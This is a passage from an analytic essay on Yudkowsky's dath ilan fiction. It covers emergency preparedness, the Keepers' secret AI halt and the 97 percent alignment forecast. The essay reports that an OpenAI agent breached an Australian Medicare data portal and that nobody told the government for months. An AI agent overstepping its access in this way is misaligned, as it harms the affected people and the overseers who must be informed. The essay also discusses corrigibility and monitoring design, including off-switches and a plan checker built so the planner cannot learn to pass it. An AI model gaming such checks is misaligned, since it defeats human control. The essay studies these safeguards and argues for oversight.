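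The American counterpart, Crimson Contagion, ended in August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services organized it with other federal agencies and twelve states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza from China to Chicago, 110 million Americans fell ill, and 586,000 died. Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge, states didn't know how to request supplies, and the country couldn't make enough protective equipment. Officials had only a few months to act before Covid arrived, so their failure to fix these faults is more forgivable than Britain's. But the faults were old. In January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, put the department's leadership of health emergencies on its High-Risk List, citing problems it had been reporting for more than a decade, including unclear roles.

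Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) offer an explanation in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared presidential votes in more than 3,000 American counties, from 1988 to 2004, with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. It gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness, although they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. Over roughly the same period, the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, about sixteen times as much.

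Because the study is observational, it can't completely rule out that some other difference between the counties explains the votes. It also doesn't show why voters ignore preparedness. They may undervalue it or never hear about it. Either way, a politician who wants to be re-elected has little reason to spend money acting on the lessons of an exercise.

Dath ilan partly avoids this problem by letting donors and investors pay for things voters might neglect. The clearest example is in *All space became a choir*, other writers' crossover with the grim science-fiction setting Warhammer 40,000. In the story, headaches become more common among psychiatric patients and people who have retired from ordinary life. Charities are already looking for cheap ways to reduce suffering, and medical investors hope for a bounty if the problem turns out to be large. After a day, one investor's researchers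 have data on thousands of cases. When hallucinations follow, Exception Handling copes with the growing number of people reporting them.

As the odds get worse, Civilization stockpiles goods, cuts back air travel and eventually holds extra invasion festivals. Many of these measures had already been designed, then shelved because their expected benefit didn't justify the cost. As the danger grows, so does the expected benefit, and officials can put the plans into effect. Cygnus's 22 lessons had no such trigger for action. The writers acknowledge that the method works less well for the worst disasters. Nobody could collect a winning bet on the end of the world, so the markets can estimate that risk only indirectly.

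### Does the fiction assume the hard part?

One reader in a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's unexplained answers observed that it is easier to describe the results of a complex system than to say how to build it. Suppose a country replaced its juries with expert detectives to improve its verdicts. The detectives would rarely find out which verdicts were wrong, so they could grow steadily more confident in bad methods and convict more innocent people.

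The same reader doubted that greater intelligence would help. A smarter drug regulator would catch more errors in applications, but smarter companies would hide their errors better, so patients might be no better off. Another reader replied that if the average citizen understood economics, confirmation bias and the prisoner's dilemma, most of these traps would disappear or never form.

Which of them is right depends on who sets the incentives. In Healy and Malhotra's account, politicians neglect preparedness because voters don't reward it. If voters knew what a dollar of preparedness was worth, they would reward it, and even a selfish politician would have a reason to spend the money. Public understanding removes that trap, but it does much less against an opponent who gains from cheating. The criminals on the day of Flight 43 were as clever as their victims, and they used everyone's sensible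 trust in expert verification to make the fraud work.

A further objection is that markets depend on power. A bet is worthless unless somebody makes the loser pay, and whoever can do that could also take the winnings. Yudkowsky addresses this more directly than his critics suggest. In Keltham's lesson, ownership is a convention that people follow only while it benefits them. If one woman came to own all the land through voluntary trades, everyone else would have no reason to respect her claim. Civilization therefore treats land as something people rent, and gives everyone a share in the rent from birth. Most of that share pays for public services, including Quiet Cities for the 5 percent of people who can't be happy in ordinary society. Children who suspect a swindle can ask for the accounts, and Keltham reads 22 pages of them before going off to play, which puts him in the 97th percentile.

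The lesson also covers force and voting. Local police work under Governance's supervision, and the public must be able to defeat them. The festival of overthrow makes the public's threat of force believable. Direct votes on policy fail by the time a city has ten thousand voters, because nobody can pay enough attention to every question.

Yudkowsky says much less about how Civilization reached this state. The history screen hides the answer from his characters, and so from most of his readers. The population's intelligence doesn't fully explain it, because that intelligence comes partly from heritage optimization, and a government that could run such a programme honestly for generations must already have been unusually well coordinated.

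## How dath ilan responds to the danger of AI, and what the comparison shows

In the background to the story of Thellim, who matches readers with novels, Yudkowsky describes how Civilization's leaders changed the course of their society in a closed meeting a few generations before the stories take place. The highest of the Keepers, the order that guards dangerous knowledge, secretly calls the Nine Legislators together. Shortly afterwards, she and the Nine summon the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. She tells them that the universe is harsher and more dangerous than people had hoped, so Civilization must shift much of its effort from thriving to surviving.

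She wants to slow or halt several major technologies, and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anybody had ever considered allowing. She also wants roughly a fifth of the world's smart people, including those not yet born, to pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security. Yudkowsky doesn't define "smart", but even if it meant only the top one in a thousand of a billion people, a fifth of them would be 200,000 people.

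The Representatives have to decide without hearing her reasons. She could explain them in principle, but Civilization has no way yet to stop the information from spreading, and she thinks telling 324 people now would add a noticeable risk.

The highest Keeper then ends her own life and destroys her brain so that nobody can revive her. The Representatives take her proposal more seriously and adopt it. This is odd, because Yudkowsky explains in the same scene why Civilization would never let leaders gain credibility by dying. Doing so would fill the leadership with people who wanted to die, so sensible voters would ignore the gesture, and a sensible leader would foresee this and not try it. One LessWrong reader pointed out that the Representatives do the opposite. Another suggested that they trust the sanity of Keepers so completely that they read her death as evidence of a terrible danger.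 That may be what Yudkowsky intended, but it means that the most drastic policy in these stories passes because of one person's reputation and the shock of her death, without any evidence the voters can check.

### What Yudkowsky states and what readers infer

The highest Keeper withholds her reasons from the Representatives, including that the danger is AI. Readers infer this from other passages, mainly one in planecrash about the Basement of the World, a secret laboratory whose researchers design AI. One reader still thought "existential risk", meaning anything that could end humanity or ruin its future, described the danger better than AI alone. The assembly restricts several technologies, and biotechnology would be an obvious candidate.

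Other hints come from characters who don't know the secret. The narrator of the 2014 April Fools' post recalls that nobody at home discussed nanotechnology, superviruses or advanced machine intelligence. He finds this suspicious, because dath ilan's experts were imaginative enough to think of such things. Computing progress had stalled about ten years before he left, though he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips. Yet there was a surprising amount of publicity about how an agent should reason if it can modify itself. He guesses that AI developers were secretly using this theory, and that officials wanted as many people as possible to check it.

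In his 2021 Facebook answers, Yudkowsky adds that ordinary education was full of two ideas from AI safety. One is orthogonality, the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The other is Goodhart's Curse, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimizes hard for it. Teachers said these lessons were about hypothetical aliens and economic dysfunction.

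Keltham knows that the Keepers have bet against a harder push to teach average children computer science. The only public explanation is that people would later vote it had been a bad idea. Keltham supposes that the subject damages some people's thinking. A reader who knows about the Basement will suspect that the Keepers want fewer potential AI developers, but Yudkowsky leaves this open.

He also leaves open the purpose of the history screen. Glowfic Wiki's *Selftopias* lists the reasons as secret. Some readers think Civilization hid its past to destroy common knowledge about AI while secret laboratories worked on making it safe. After meeting gods in Golarion, Keltham wonders instead whether dath ilan once had gods too, and whether the screen stops people from learning enough to pray to them. He also notices that he never heard any standard speculation about superhuman agents, although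 plenty of people should have enjoyed thinking about them.

Exception Handling has no role in any of these passages. The Keepers raise the alarm, the Legislators and Representatives decide, and the Basement does the research, so the AI response belongs to the Keepers and Governance. This fits how the service works elsewhere, because declaring an exception alerts everyone involved, and the Keepers wanted almost nobody to know.

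### An emergency machine that exists only on paper

The Basement does prepare for emergencies. In the planecrash passage reproduced in the post *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, its researchers have worked out the theory of a "Limited Creation", an AI they could build quickly if they had to. They refuse to build one in advance because they regard it as a bomb that might go off despite any safeguards. Flight 43's crew likewise carried a route they hoped never to fly, but a finished AI, unlike a printed route, might be dangerous even if it were never used.

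The machine is designed to be corrigible, which roughly means that it lets its makers correct it and switch it off. Yudkowsky explains the rules with the old story of an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the workshop. The task must have limits, including how long the cauldron has to stay full, and the machine must treat a 99.9 percent chance of success as no worse than a 99.99 percent chance. It stops searching when it finds an adequate plan, or after a fixed time such as five minutes, because a search for the best possible plan tends to end at some extreme, where other things are more likely to break.

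The AI needs an off-switch, and so does everything it designs, because it might build other machines that would keep running after it was switched off. A separate component checks each plan, for example for whether a one-day task will have effects over the following year. This component outputs only yes or no, and the planning component never uses that result to improve its plan. These limits presumably keep the planner from learning how to pass the check.

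One rule uses "exception" in the programmer's sense. The machine scores outcomes between 0 and 1 and normally ignores probabilities below one in a million. If scores had no upper limit, a harm scored at a trillion with a one-in-a-billion chance would count for 1,000 and outweigh every ordinary concern. With scores capped at 1, a one-in-a-million event can count for at most a millionth. If the machine finds that something less likely than that is still affecting its plans, it has to throw an exception.

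Yudkowsky admits that some of the rules are much easier to name than to write as mathematics. For instance, the machine should have little impact beyond its task. But if its makers told it to minimize impact, it might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died, so that the cure changed less. The researchers also reject the most elegant option, a machine that understands corrigibility well enough to invent safeguards they forgot. They think anyone who could trust such a machine should be building something better than an emergency stopgap.

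### How 97 percent became a forecast about AI

The market gives a 97 percent chance of reviving the frozen dead, which Keltham finds ridiculously high for a prediction about the distant future. At that level of confidence, the Keepers could make about thirty such statements and expect to be wrong once.

Some readers treat the figure as dath ilan's chance of solving alignment, the problem of making advanced AI do what its makers intend. They reason that an AI with the wrong goals would probably destroy the frozen along with everyone else, and that reviving a damaged brain is so difficult that Civilization will need advanced AI to do it. If both are true, somebody has solved alignment in nearly every future where the frozen are revived.

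The second assumption carries most of the weight. There are two ways for the dead to return:

- chance of revival = chance of revival with aligned AI + chance of revival without it

The market gives only the total probability. All 97 percentage points could come from solving alignment, or 20 could come from that and 77 from Civilization leaving AI unbuilt while medicine slowly catches up. One reader noted that the figure is compatible with a chance of less than 1 percent of ever solving alignment. The figure does suggest that Civilization expects to avoid an AI catastrophe, but it could do that without solving alignment.

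Another reader asked what the price could mean when most bettors have never heard of the danger. If the Keepers set it by outbidding everyone, the price is closer to a press statement than a market forecast. A defender replied that ordinary people might decline to bet against better-informed Keepers. But the Keepers' bets reveal some of what they know, so they can't both make the price fully accurate and keep their secrets perfectly.

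The supposed confirmation from Yudkowsky is second-hand. Thomas Kwa's collection of passages includes a note that Yudkowsky confirmed the figure means dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 percent of worlds. On LessWrong, a defender of the same reading wrote more weakly that he had messaged Yudkowsky, who "seems to agree". The post's original title also attributed the 97 percent to Yudkowsky, but Kwa changed it after readers complained. The private exchange is decent evidence of what Yudkowsky believes about his invented world, but, as another commenter objected, it doesn't make the inference from Keltham's words any sounder.

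### What Yudkowsky wants on Earth

In his nonfiction, Yudkowsky also calls for a halt, but a public one. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for immediate agreements between countries to stop large AI training runs, and for governments to track every advanced chip sold. He wanted them to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop such runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, again urge an international halt. They propose international monitoring of even fairly small clusters of advanced chips, and a ban on publishing research that makes AI more efficient.

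The highest Keeper would recognize the monitoring and the limits on research. But dath ilan needs no airstrikes, because it has a single government and so no rival state can refuse the agreement. It also acted while few people knew the technology was possible. On Earth, the companies building AI advertise it, so any halt would need the support of people who know what they are giving up.

Whether such a halt is necessary depends partly on how many attempts developers get. Yudkowsky thinks the first serious failure could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that safeguards can improve step by step along with the models. If Leike is right, putting a fifth of the world's best minds to work in a basement would be an excessive precaution, and they would learn less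 than people who can study working systems.

Earth's preparations for an AI emergency are at an early stage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND, 2025) covers how to detect, escalate and contain such incidents. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, September 2026). The channel resembles the emergency radio bands that Civilization keeps clear, but it will help only if somebody notices an incident and decides to report it.

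That second step has already failed once. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Australian officials couldn't respond to a breach they hadn't heard about. Similarly, Exception Handling sent no escort to Flight 43 because criminals had convinced it that the plane was still in contact.

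### Could anyone keep the secret, and should they?

Several readers find the secrecy the least believable part of dath ilan. One pointed out that in a free market, the company with the fastest computers drives the others out of business, so officials can stop chips from improving only if everyone cooperates, and people would notice that cooperation. Ben Pace and other defenders could have partly answered this by pointing to Civilization's habits. People there learn to take a dangerous idea to a Keeper, as the inventor of nuclear weapons did, and projects that the Keepers bet against mostly don't happen. Many people could each realize that AI is possible without ever discussing it in public.

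Silence can be informative, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The narrator of the 2014 post makes the same kind of inference from what people in dath ilan never mentioned, but only after he reaches Earth.

In Ozy Brennan's story *dark ilan*, a man notices such gaps at home. Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence, works out that thinking machines are possible and keeps it to himself for two years. He reports it when he can't stand his job any longer, and goes to live in the Basement, where one resident in ten made the same discovery. Then he starts to doubt the explanation for the history screen. A Keeper tells him that the main danger is letting people see how quickly computers improve. Vellam replies that this would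 only require hiding the century or two before the first computer, and asks why anyone would hide whether fire came before farming. Self-driving cars and trading algorithms, which everybody can see, are much bigger hints.

In Brennan's answer, AI is a small secret, safe enough to use as a test of character. It hides a larger secret, that the universe is already full of superintelligences, which past humans summoned with dark rites. This answer does give Exception Handling a role, since Merrin's endless simulations prepare her for the superintelligences' return. Vellam has calculated that 83 percent of what Merrin trains for has never come up in a real emergency, and the Keeper replies that a situation that had come up before would be usual.

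Vellam's argument about the history screen works just as well against Yudkowsky's own version. Brennan also shows how one justified secret can protect another, because a citizen who has learned to stop asking when a Keeper mentions dangerous information can't tell a good reason for secrecy from a bad one. Brennan's Keepers turn out to be honest and well-meaning, but no outsider could have caught them if they weren't.

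Yudkowsky acknowledges the problem through Keltham, who says that if the Keepers were corrupt, they could be steering Civilization through their unexplained bets. Dath ilan usually guards against this by having the Keepers and Governance watch each other, and by having the public rehearse overthrowing the government every year. On AI, however, the highest Keeper and all nine Legislators agreed, and the public can't rebel against a policy it doesn't know about. The new surveillance would also help officials detect a rebellion early.

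One LessWrong reader proposed that dath ilan should have told everyone that AI was possible and dangerous, and then not built it. Dath ilani are good at coordinating, which would help more with an open ban than with a secret, because everyone could watch for violations. This seems right to the extent that dath ilani are as sensible as Yudkowsky makes them. The case for secrecy is stronger if a handful of reckless people could do the damage alone, since even if 99.9 percent of a billion people accepted the ban, a million would not.

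Another reader suggested a bet that an open society could use to measure the danger. Suppose that Alice expects the world to end within five years and Bob doesn't. Bob gives her $50,000 now, and she owes him $200,000 in five years if the world still exists. Leaving interest aside, she expects to gain only if she puts the chance of survival below 25 percent, since a quarter of $200,000 is $50,000. Unlike in an ordinary bet on doom, Alice gets the money while she can still spend it. However, Bob has to trust that she will save $200,000 for a future she doesn't expect, so the price would depend on her credit as well as on the danger.

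### What an invented world can be evidence for

Yudkowsky himself has explained why nobody should treat dath ilan's success as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained about people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of real AI. A forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one and describe it vividly. He parodied a story written like a forecast, in which the hero has a 30 percent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 percent chance of carrying a crowbar. Readers who remember the novelist's chosen outcome may judge it more likely than it is.

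The objection applies fully to the 97 percent figure. A number an author gives to a character isn't evidence of how likely a real society would be to survive AI, even if the author is an expert and believes it. Citing dath ilan can also make an argument seem more authoritative than it is. One critic on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky appeals to a utopia of invented geniuses who agree with him that his opponents are wrong.

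People can still take proposals from a story and judge them regardless of whether they worked in the story. They have already done this with the Basement's design rules. Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers to write their own list of principles for a corrigible machine, and the replies were good enough that another writer expanded one of them in *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*. Researchers can check each rule for loopholes or test a version of it on an existing AI system, and drop any that fail.

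Governments could do the same with the emergency procedures. A regulator might send an AI company evidence of a simulated breach, without warning, and time how long the news takes to reach the right official in the affected country. The regulator could then compare the result with the Medicare case, where this took about three months. A second drill could include a false report that everything is fine, because such a report defeated Exception Handling.
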